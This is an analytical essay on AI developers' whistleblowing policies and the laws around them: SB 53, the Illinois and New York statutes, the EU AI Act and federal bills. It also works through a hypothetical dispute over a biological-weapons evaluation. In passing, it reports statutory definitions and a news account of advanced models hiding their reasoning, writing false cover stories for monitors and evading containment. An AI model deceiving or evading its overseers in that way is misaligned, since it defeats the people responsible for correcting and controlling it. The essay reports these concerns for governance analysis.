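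Companies in other industries publish more. The institute cites Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as examples of openness about internal whistleblowing systems, including annual statistics. All three are open despite having trade secrets and legal risks. Microsoft is the closest comparison because it also sells AI, although the institute refers to its general whistleblowing system, not AI-specific rules. Volkswagen had a major emissions scandal and Siemens a major bribery scandal, so outside pressure may partly explain their openness.

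Employees and journalists can hold a company to a published promise. That may be the most practical reason for secrecy, though none of the AI companies has offered it. If Google published its 90-day limit, someone who had waited 120 days after reporting a concern could point to it. Legal departments may dislike that accountability, but it is a large part of why *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* and similar appeals call for the full texts. Google and Meta could meet much of the demand with little work, since both say they have already written the rules and would only need to remove internal links and contact details.

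## California's SB 53 and the other laws that require internal channels

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required the largest AI developers to give certain staff an anonymous way to report dangers and violations internally. The act turned some of the industry's voluntary promises into law, and this duty applies whether or not a company publishes its concern-raising policy.

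### Which companies and staff SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later training, such as fine-tuning, counts towards the total. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. No frontier developer may retaliate against someone for a protected report, but only large ones must run an internal channel.

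In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and considered only OpenAI large. That list is probably too short now. SpaceX's revenue has counted towards xAI's total since SpaceX bought it in February, and Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework that it says covers SB 53. Companies rarely disclose how much computing power they use, so outsiders cannot compile a definitive list.

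The law gives most protection to covered employees, who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to model weights, which leads to death, injury or property loss.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
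- A model deceives its developer to get round monitoring or controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Institute for Law & AI points out that this could cover a large share of a company's staff, since anyone who works on information security helps prevent the theft of weights. Or it could cover only the few people in charge of catastrophic risks, and a court may have to decide. The engineer with the outdated biological-weapons tests would probably qualify on either reading if testing was part of the job, but a product engineer who noticed the same problem in a launch meeting might not.

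SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover contractors. An analysis by the California Legislature lists their removal among the changes to the bill. This is a serious gap, because AI companies often hire contractors to attack models in search of weaknesses and to run safety evaluations. OpenAI's own policy goes beyond what the law requires by covering contractors.

### What staff can report

SB 53 protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the Act's rules on transparency and safety frameworks.

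The threshold for a catastrophic risk is high. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
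- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage. The Institute for Law & AI objects that a cyberattack falls outside the definition if a human directs the model, however large the attack. The definition would also exclude a case where a model contributed to hundreds of deaths at different times and places, because the deaths would not arise from a single incident.

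The engineer would struggle to report a catastrophic danger under this definition, because they know only that nobody tested the final model, not that it is dangerous. It would be easier to report a violation of SB 53, which requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. A company that promises in its framework to retest a model after further training and then fails to do so has broken state law. SB 53 thus partly addresses the Right to Warn letter's complaint that whistleblower law protects only reports of illegal activity, by making some broken promises illegal.

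Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower provision, protects any employee who reports a breach of SB 53, not just covered employees. SB 53 also bans materially false statements about a company's compliance with its framework, so staff are legally protected if they report such statements to managers or the authorities, but not if they go to the press.

A company can still change its framework, and it has 30 days to publish a material change and the justification for it. It could therefore delete its retesting promise, launch the model the next day and explain the change weeks later. The engineer would have no broken promise to report, although they could report a missing justification once the 30 days had passed.

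Covered employees can make either kind of report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The statute does not define "federal authority", and the institute warns that the term may exclude members of Congress. The institute also doubts that a report of danger would lead to much action, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law, and no federal body has established jurisdiction over these risks.

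### What the internal channel must do

Section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code, reproduced by FindLaw, requires a large developer to provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports from covered employees. Each month, the company must tell the person who made the report how the investigation is going and what it has done in response. The company therefore needs a way to reply to someone whose name it does not know. Alphabet's postal address for complaints to its Audit Committee would not be enough on its own.

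The monthly update requirement is more demanding than anything in OpenAI's or Anthropic's published rules. But SB 53 sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, so a company could report every month for a year that the work continues. Even so, the engineer would learn quickly if the company planned to do nothing before the launch, and could then go to the attorney general.

The company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This makes it harder for a compliance team to keep a complaint from leadership, but a quarterly update may come too late if a launch is days away. If the reporter has alleged wrongdoing by an officer or director, the company need not share the material with that person. Read literally, the exception still allows the company to tell the accused. It also covers only people the reporter has accused, so if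 the engineer blames the launch team without knowing which executive approved the shortcut, that executive will receive the report along with the other officers and directors.

Every frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights, and the statute describes two ways to do so. The company can display a notice in the workplace at all times, give new staff an equivalent notice, and periodically send one to remote workers. Or it can send every covered employee a written notice each year and make sure they acknowledge it.

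SB 53 does not define what makes an internal channel "reasonable". The Institute for Law & AI worries that a company could have the channel run by its own lawyers or by an executive who might be the subject of a report. It also found that an employee may use the anonymous channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger or violation, but SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for the belief. An honest employee with weak evidence could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished them.

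### Retaliation claims and penalties

Employees who sue for retaliation usually have trouble proving why the company acted. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies discriminating, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

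SB 53 makes such cases easier for employees to win. The employee must show that the report probably contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. This helps employees less than the European Union's presumption of retaliation does. SB 53 would have helped the OpenAI executive only if she had reported a catastrophic danger or a violation of law, and a concern about child safety may be neither.

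A court can award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. It can also issue a temporary order against the company while the case continues, and the order stays in force if the company appeals. When deciding whether to issue one, the court must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence. For someone who has just lost their job, a temporary order may be more useful than damages several years later.

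Government penalties are much weaker. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that breaks its own framework, makes a false statement or fails to report an incident. These penalties do not cover failing to run the internal channel or send monthly updates. According to the institute, California's Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for breaching the whistleblower rules. That is at most 0.002 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. Employees may therefore have to go to court to enforce the channel rules, and an anonymous reporter who never got a monthly update would probably have to give up their anonymity to sue.

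From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. It will probably exclude reports made only within the company.

### How OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules compare with the law

AIWI lists four gaps between OpenAI's policy and SB 53. The policy does not commit the company to monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, annual notices about employees' rights, or a separate process for complaints about senior leaders.

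The points about monthly updates and quarterly reports are right. The one about notices combines two options in the law, since a company that permanently displays a notice need not also send one every year. The fourth overstates the law, which doesn't require a separate process for complaints about leaders. It only says that companies don't have to send the quarterly reports to the accused person. OpenAI would still be wise to create a separate process.

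| SB 53 | OpenAI's policy | Anthropic's published rules |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous channel for covered employees | Integrity Line, open to all personnel | Navex hotline, for breaches of the RSP |
| Monthly updates to the reporter | For misconduct, an update within 30 days, with exceptions; for AI Safety Concerns, notice when the review ends | No schedule |
| Reports and responses go to officers and directors each quarter | Board committees may hear of some reports | Quarterly updates to the board on all RSP reports |
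| No duty to share a report with an officer or director it accuses | No stated rule | Reporters can choose a recipient other than the RSO |

These omissions do not prove that a company is breaking the law. SB 53 applies to OpenAI whatever its policy contains, and the company may already send monthly updates and brief its directors without having written this down. But employees who have read only the policy do not know to expect a monthly update, so they cannot tell when one is missing.

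SB 53 may also determine how OpenAI's policy treats a test that the team forgot to run. The policy counts a breach of the law as misconduct even if it was unintentional, which is not the case for a breach of the company's own AI policies. If the Preparedness Framework is part of the framework OpenAI publishes under SB 53, failing to follow it breaks the law. The engineer could then ask for a formal investigation, and it would help to mention SB 53 in the report.

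Anthropic's published reporting rules cover the RSP, which Anthropic calls its voluntary policy, but the company uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53. The framework covers risks such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, while the RSP's current thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. A researcher who found that Anthropic had skipped a required cyberattack test might therefore be reporting a breach of state law that falls outside the RSP.

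Anthropic describes its anonymous channel as one for reporting RSP violations. It may also accept other reports there, or provide for them in unpublished policies. Anthropic could clarify this by stating that staff can use the channel to report breaches of the Frontier Compliance Framework.

### Illinois and New York

Illinois has largely copied California's channel. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same definition of a covered employee, the same two grounds for a report, and the same monthly and quarterly duties as California's. Staff can also report to the state's emergency management agency.

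Illinois's remedies are weaker than California's. Its Act leaves out California's rules on attorney's fees, the burden of proof and temporary court orders, and it creates no right for individuals to sue over violations. The state's general Whistleblower Act may fill some of the gap. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises the bill as amending that law to ban retaliation against people who disclose violations in good faith.

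Illinois staff will also have less to report during 2027, because the duty to publish and follow a safety framework does not begin until 1 January 2028. Until then, breaking a framework promise will not violate the Illinois Act. Annual independent audits start on the same date. They must cover compliance with the framework and transparency rules but need not cover the whistleblower rules, so an auditor could approve a company without testing its hotline.

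The Illinois text also seems to contain a drafting error. It exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, but refers to reports under Section 30, while the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A court would probably see what the legislature meant, but the legislature should still correct the error. Employees who are nervous about reporting need to know that a journalist cannot obtain their reports through a records request.

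New York's original RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, banned retaliation against employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state attorney general. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that amendments signed on 27 March 2026 removed these protections. Unlike SB 53, the current text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no whistleblower section and requires no internal channel.

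New York staff have lost a protection designed for AI, but the state's general whistleblower law still protects them fairly well. The Institute for Law & AI describes that law as broader than California's because it covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial danger to public health or safety, even if the danger threatens only one person. Like SB 53, the RAISE Act requires developers to follow their safety frameworks, so staff can report a breach as a violation of law.

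### The European Union

The Whistleblowing Directive is older than the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems and the most powerful general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the directive to reports of breaches of the Act. An employee in Paris who reports that a developer skipped a risk assessment the Act requires should get the directive's protections, including secrecy about their identity and feedback within three months. The EU appendix to OpenAI's policy already protects reports about possible breaches of any applicable EU law, so the company did not need to rewrite it.

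The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, focuses more on workplace culture. Under Measure 8.3, companies that sign the code's safety chapter promise to promote a healthy attitude to risk. Signs of this attitude include staff who know how to raise concerns, internal channels that people use, yearly reminders about the company's whistleblower policy, and easy access to that policy for staff, for example on the company's website.

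Measure 8.3 of the EU's code of practice covers whether people use an internal channel, while SB 53 only requires the company to provide one. But the code lists signs of a good culture rather than separate duties, so a regulator would find it hard to penalise a company for lacking one of those signs. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

### Federal law and Digital Realty v. Somers

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires audit committees at companies listed on American stock exchanges, including Alphabet and Meta, to have procedures for complaints about accounting and auditing. Employees must be able to raise these concerns confidentially and anonymously. The requirement does little for the engineer, because it doesn't cover a flawed biological-weapons test. But if the company lied to investors about its testing, the engineer might be able to report securities fraud.

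Even then, the engineer's legal protection would depend on whom they told. Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, but they have only 180 days to file a retaliation complaint with the Department of Labor. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives whistleblowers at least six years to sue, lets them go straight to federal court and doubles their back pay.

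Paul Somers, a vice-president at the data-centre owner Digital Realty, sued under Dodd-Frank after the company fired him. He said he had reported suspected breaches of securities law to senior managers, but he had not told the SEC. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled against him in Digital Realty v. Somers, because Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC.

An employee who follows a company's request to raise concerns internally first could be fired before contacting the SEC and so lose the stronger federal remedy. The ruling does not affect SB 53, which expressly protects internal reports.

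As introduced in the U.S. Senate, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect current and former employees and contractors across the country who raise concerns about AI internally. It covers reports of violations of federal law, security flaws that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger. It would also protect reports to any member or committee of Congress, which would remove the doubt about whether Meta's code protects staff who speak to a Senate committee.

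Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could waive them or force the employee into arbitration first. The bill does not require companies to provide an internal channel, so it would add to SB 53 rather than replace it.

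As of June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792* showed no Senate action on the bill since it was sent to committee on 15 May 2025. In August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to expand the current proposals.

Another federal bill could weaken state law before Congress replaces it. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a June proposal that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a freeze broad enough to include its labour rules could end California's requirement that developers provide an internal channel.

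### What a company's promise adds to the law

A company's policy can protect people and concerns that the law leaves out, and it may be an employee's only protection when a safety concern involves no violation of law. OpenAI's policy covers contractors and accepts safety concerns far below SB 53's threshold. It also commits the company to acknowledging misconduct reports within two business days, which no American law requires.

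Employees may not be able to enforce these promises. According to AIWI, a policy creates legal rights only if it does so explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim them. Most American technology workers are employed at will, and their contracts usually preserve the company's freedom to dismiss them. If OpenAI fired an employee for raising a safety concern in good faith, the employee could point to the company's ban on retaliation, but a court might treat the ban as only a statement of intent.

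A company could use SB 53 to make its promises binding. The safety framework it publishes under the law must describe the internal governance that puts the framework into practice, and the company must comply with the framework. If Anthropic moved its reporting rules from the voluntary RSP into its Frontier Compliance Framework, or OpenAI added a deadline for answering safety concerns to its own framework, breaking those rules could cost the company up to $1 million per violation.

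## Safety concerns that break no rule

A binding promise helps an employee who can show that the company broke it, but many safety concerns involve no broken promise. A researcher may think a model is more dangerous than its test results suggest, or that the company is training the next one too soon, even though everyone involved has followed procedure and told the truth.

An investigator can check a reported violation against a written rule or commitment, such as a promise to run a test by a certain date. When the reported danger breaks no rule, the investigator has to judge how likely the harm is, often from thin evidence. The reporter may also be disputing a decision made by the people the company appointed to make it. Finding that they were wrong means overruling them, and a compliance department rarely has the knowledge or authority to do that.

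### A disputed test one week before launch

Suppose an evaluator has tested whether a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The model answers 52 per cent of the questions correctly. This is below the company's danger threshold of 60 per cent, so the company clears the model for release next week. But the testing protocol allows only one attempt at each question, and a real attacker could keep trying. The evaluator picks 20 questions at random, gives the model ten attempts at each, and gets a correct answer to 14 of them, or 70 per cent.

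The head of the launch has seen these results and isn't persuaded. An amateur with ten answers might not know which one was right. Twenty questions are also so few that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 85 per cent. But the evaluator may still be right, in which case the company is about to release a model that can help people make weapons. Nobody has broken the protocol or hidden a result, and the model has not formally crossed the threshold.

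Anthropic's only public reporting policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), so the evaluator would need to cite a clause of the RSP. The closest one in the current version is a general principle in which Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk. Anthropic ran a test and wrote it up, so the evaluator would have to argue that one attempt per question was too little effort.

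The evaluator might do better to comment on a Risk Report. While drafting these reports, Anthropic asks staff to point out weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and their comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). But Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each model. If a much more capable model launches between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis, for which the RSP describes no feedback step.

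OpenAI's policy clearly allows the evaluator to raise the complaint as an AI Safety Concern, since OpenAI lists emerging risks from new capabilities among its examples. The review, which is not a formal investigation, would check only whether the decision makers knew enough. If the head of the launch had kept the second set of results from the Safety Advisory Group, the review could correct that. If the group had seen them and accepted the argument about amateurs, Compliance could close the case, and its answer might not come until after the launch.

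Under California's SB 53, the evaluator would need reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk posed a specific and substantial danger. The 20 questions are fair evidence that the test was weak, but weaker evidence that the model would contribute to more than 50 deaths. A lawyer could argue either side, and the evaluator might find out which was right only by losing the job and suing. The law also doesn't require anyone to settle the technical dispute before the launch, and the first monthly update could arrive three weeks after the launch.

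Staff at other companies would have even less to rely on. Even if Google DeepMind's internal rules are as broad as its answers to the Future of Life Institute suggest, its seven-day limit would allow it to wait until launch day to acknowledge a report. Meta's planned protocol would raise the same doubts as SB 53, and under xAI's rules the evaluator appears to have nothing to report.

AIWI advises insiders to consider, before they report a problem, how likely it is that senior management is unaware of it. That is good advice, and this case is so hard because the managers already know about the second set of results. A company would probably want to know about a forgotten test, but here the evaluator is asking managers to reconsider an argument they have rejected.

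### How a looser framework narrows what staff can report

If a policy accepts only reports of breaches of the safety framework, the company changes what staff can report every time it edits the framework. The evaluator's complaint would have fallen under three different rules at Anthropic in three years.

| Version of the RSP | Rule on drawing out a model's abilities in tests | Could the evaluator report a breach? |
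|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Specific methods, such as spending 1 per cent of computing power on this work and leaving a sixfold safety buffer | Yes, if the testers skipped one |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Match the effort expected of potential attackers | Arguably, since an attacker would try more than once |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk | Only by arguing that one attempt was too little |

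One of the shortfalls Anthropic found in its 2024 review of its own compliance was almost the same flaw. Some tests left out techniques such as best-of-N (taking the best of several attempts), and the company began tracking such gaps.

Anthropic had sensible reasons for dropping the specific methods. New research can quickly make them out of date, and a test fixed in advance may miss a new danger. A team could also use exactly 1 per cent of its computing power on a bad test. But an employee could check whether the team had used 1 per cent, whereas "significant effort" is a matter of opinion and the RSO decides what it means.

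A smaller edit had the same effect. In May 2025, when Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections, it also changed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop. The old wording explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control, while the new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders. Under the old wording, a security engineer who feared that a skilled colleague could steal the model weights could have reported a possible breach. The colleague is just as able to steal them under the new wording, but the standard does not require Anthropic to prevent it. Anthropic argued that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that the biological threat it had in mind was many users getting round a model's safeguards.

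The change that drew the most criticism concerned pausing. Until February 2026, the RSP committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The commitment was somewhat flexible, because if Anthropic could not put the required ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it would act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. Even so, an employee could check whether Anthropic was keeping the commitment using facts visible inside the company, such as what a model could do and which safeguards were running.

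Version 3 replaced this with promises that depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed in two situations involving a "highly capable" model, its term for one that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's protections are worse.

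An employee who thinks Anthropic should have paused would therefore need to know what rival companies are about to build, or how well they protect it. Few employees know this, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't know either. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. The clarification is reassuring about Anthropic's intentions, but it doesn't require a pause, so staff can't report a decision not to pause as a breach of it.

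The definition of "highly capable" has changed too. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools were dramatically speeding up research but other factors slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed level. This fits the company's aim of capturing the start of runaway self-improvement. But the same definition determines when the promises to delay apply and helps determine when an outside review is required, so the clarification changed the scope of several possible reports.

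### Anthropic's reasons for the change

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the public depends on the whole industry. It reasons that if one careful company stops development while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful company loses its chance to do safety research on the best models.

Anthropic also found its old thresholds hard to apply. In its explanation of version 3, the company says that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to help settle the question, and the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

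Two other reasons concern what a company can do alone. Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. A company may also be unable to achieve some protections that later models might need. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its old structure by defining the later safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit.

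The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change and restore the credibility of its commitments. The institute's reviewers are experts but not neutral. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that prominent panel members share its worries. GovAI is less critical. It prefers honesty about constraints to a promise the company would not keep, but fears that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

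GovAI is probably right about the pledge to pause, because a pledge that nobody expects a company to honour gives staff false confidence. But Anthropic's reasons concern what it can realistically do, and none of them explains why it should hear less from its staff. It could drop the duty to pause and still promise a proper answer to any employee who thinks it should pause.

The new version gives Anthropic more freedom to take risks, but it also requires the company to disclose more about them. Staff can now report a concern if a Risk Report is late, if Anthropic hides a redaction, or if it fails to explain why a model's benefits justify its risks. These duties are useful, and an employee can check whether the company has met most of them.

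Ambiguous thresholds also weaken reports that do fit the policy. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automated research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A researcher who disagreed could file a noncompliance report, because crossing the threshold brought new duties. The person handling the report would then have to settle the same subjective question as in the evaluator's case.

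### Anthropic's broader claim about scope

Anthropic says it accepts a wider range of concerns than its public policy shows. In both late 2025 and 2026, it told the Future of Life Institute that its internal rules explicitly cover credible safety concerns that may not involve a breach of any specific policy, including scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. If that is right, the evaluator could report the concern under those rules.

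In the same 2026 survey, however, Anthropic described its unpublished whistleblowing policy as covering potential violations of "law, company policies, and our standards". The two answers are compatible if "standards" is broad enough to include a good-faith worry about a weak test. Staff can presumably check the policy, but outsiders can't tell whether a general safety concern leads to an investigation, a conversation or only a promise not to retaliate.

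OpenAI ticked the same box, and anyone can check its answer against the published definition of an AI Safety Concern. In both surveys, it did not tick the Future of Life Institute's box for misleading communications to outsiders about AI capabilities. The evaluator might well want to report that kind of communication if the company published the 52 per cent and left out the 70. They could probably still call it an AI Safety Concern, but OpenAI has not said that they can.

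### Staff fears about unreleased models

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their employers can safely release their most powerful internal models. Her report, published on 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who told her that the models were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

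A reporting channel could do more with some of these fears than with others. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. An employee who reports this behaviour can attach logs, and a colleague can try to reproduce it. Some deception of this kind may count as a critical safety incident under SB 53.

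The belief that the company should stop training is different, because checking logs can't settle it and the decision belongs to the chief executive and the board. Some employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. That fear is a prediction, so a compliance officer can't investigate it until executives have put profits first.

Leaders at these companies already know about the danger, and some have said so in public. Mills quotes Anthropic's alignment lead, who wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Sam Altman praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for limits across the industry. This openness is healthy, but it means that an OpenAI employee who reported the same fear would be telling decision makers something they had already heard. A review that checks only whether decision makers are informed would therefore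 add little.

Mills reports that staff are debating a plan to keep the strongest models inside the company, which would remove another opportunity to raise concerns. OpenAI prefers staff to start with ordinary discussion, but a model that never launches has no launch meeting, even though thousands of employees and AI agents may be using it. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before a model spreads through the company.

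Anthropic's staff have a little more to cite when they raise such concerns. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. However, the company only has to explain the danger, and it can keep using the model while it writes the analysis.

Both companies responded to the story. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and noted that the company had delayed a recent model's early training to allow for more security. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

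The story shows that many serious concerns can exist at two companies with published policies without anyone alleging that a rule was broken. It does not prove that internal channels failed. Some of the sources may have filed reports and got nowhere, and others may have argued their case in meetings or never raised it at all. People also talk to reporters to win an internal argument.

### How much a policy should cover

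A policy that covers only rule violations produces clear findings. An investigator can say whether the company broke clause 4, often without being an expert in biology. The accused know what they have to answer. A right to report violations is also easier for reporters to rely on than a right to report anything worrying.

Companies also need to be able to settle decisions. A large developer employs hundreds of people with strong and conflicting views about risk, and if any launch could be formally investigated, whoever lost the argument over it would be tempted to request an investigation. OpenAI asks staff to consider whether a decision was well meant, soundly reasoned and properly debated. If it was, the company says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". Researchers will also be less open about their doubts in test reports if a wrong judgement could get them investigated.

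A model can still be unsafe when its developers mean well and debate vigorously. OpenAI's advice works well for choosing between two reasonable product plans, where a mistake is easy to correct. In the evaluator's case, the company would discover its mistake only when someone used the model.

A narrow scope also lets the company decide what counts as a problem, because the company writes the rules. Rules are least reliable for new dangers. After years of trying, Anthropic found that it could not define its own thresholds well enough to apply them with confidence. A policy that accepts only reports of breaches works only if the company foresaw whatever the reporter is worried about.

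Companies can accept any serious safety concern and protect whoever raises it, while reserving formal investigations and discipline for violations. OpenAI's written policy largely does this, but it doesn't provide an answer to the question the evaluator asked. The compliance team could require someone who took no part in the decision to write a page before the launch explaining whether the test was good enough and why. The company could still launch, but it would first have to address the evidence.

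### Four possible remedies

None of the following appears to have a public record of resolving a dispute about AI safety, so the case for each is based on how it would probably work.

**An appeal to the board.** The board can stop a launch, which makes it more useful to the evaluator than another committee. At OpenAI, winning over the Safety Advisory Group might not be enough, because leadership can override it, a power the Future of Life Institute recommends removing. Anthropic's board already makes some technical decisions. Both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from competitors.

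Directors have little time to hear appeals and might defer to the executives who brief them. They would also get too many appeals unless the company limited them to concerns about severe harms, such as mass deaths or the loss of control over a model. An appeal made a week before a launch would need its own deadline. If the director hearing it could not decide before the launch, a short delay would be the sensible default for harms this severe.

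An outside technical reviewer could run the full set of questions with ten attempts each and replace an argument about 20 questions with a proper result. Anthropic has good rules for choosing outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, their success should not depend entirely on firms like it, and they may publish their disagreements. But Anthropic admits that no well-established organisations exist for this work, and it gives reviewers 30 days to comment, which is far too long for the evaluator to wait.

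A company can save time by arranging outside review in advance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that the teams handling their reports can bring in outside experts without approval, but none said it had a standing agreement with one. Without such an agreement, an investigator would have to find an expert and negotiate a contract, secrecy terms and access to the model in the week before launch.

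OpenAI already uses outside testers who could do the work. It told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers received early versions of GPT-5.5, and that at least one evaluator of the model could use a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. SecureBio tested the model's biological capabilities and could presumably repeat the evaluator's experiment within days. But OpenAI did not list SecureBio among the testers with no financial ties to the company, so an employee might doubt SecureBio's independence.

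**Recorded dissent.** The evaluator would write down the objection, and the company would have to attach it to the papers executives use to decide on a launch. This remedy takes the least effort and is the easiest to fit into a week. It would also settle what OpenAI's review is meant to establish, since nobody could later claim that the decision makers had not seen the second set of results. After several years, a company could check whose warnings had proved right.

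Anthropic similarly sends the comments it collects on Risk Reports to the board and the trust, but normally only after the chief executive and the RSO have approved the report. Directors therefore learn about any disagreement after the decision has been made. Sending the comments a few days earlier would take almost no extra effort.

Recorded dissent does not bind executives, who can read it and launch anyway. Company lawyers may also dislike having written warnings that a court could see, and might press staff to soften them. A technical objection is hard to make anonymously when only a few people ran the test.

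AIWI runs a service called **Third Opinion** for insiders who want to ask about a concern without revealing confidential information. AIWI describes it as anonymous consultation, through a secure platform, with independent experts whom the insider and AIWI choose together. The evaluator could ask whether a test that allows one attempt per question tends to understate what a model can do, and whether an amateur could plausibly pick out the right answer from ten. An expert can answer both in general terms.

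The service would be most useful while the evaluator is still wondering whether the worry is reasonable. An expert's agreement might give them the confidence to escalate it and later help show that they had reasonable grounds. If the expert disagreed, that might prevent a pointless dispute. The expert could not say whether this particular model is dangerous without seeing the confidential results, and the service could not delay the launch or make the company reply. Staff would still have to phrase their questions carefully, because OpenAI treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, and a very specific question about a test can reveal both the company and the person asking.

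## The campaign to make AI companies publish their policies

AIWI, which runs the Third Opinion service, also leads the main public effort to get companies to publish their concern-raising policies. It launched the campaign, Publish Your Policies, on 30 July 2025 at a National Whistleblower Day event on Capitol Hill. The campaign targets OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral, but not the Chinese developers. AIWI wants each company to put its full policy online and then publish evidence of how well its reporting system works.

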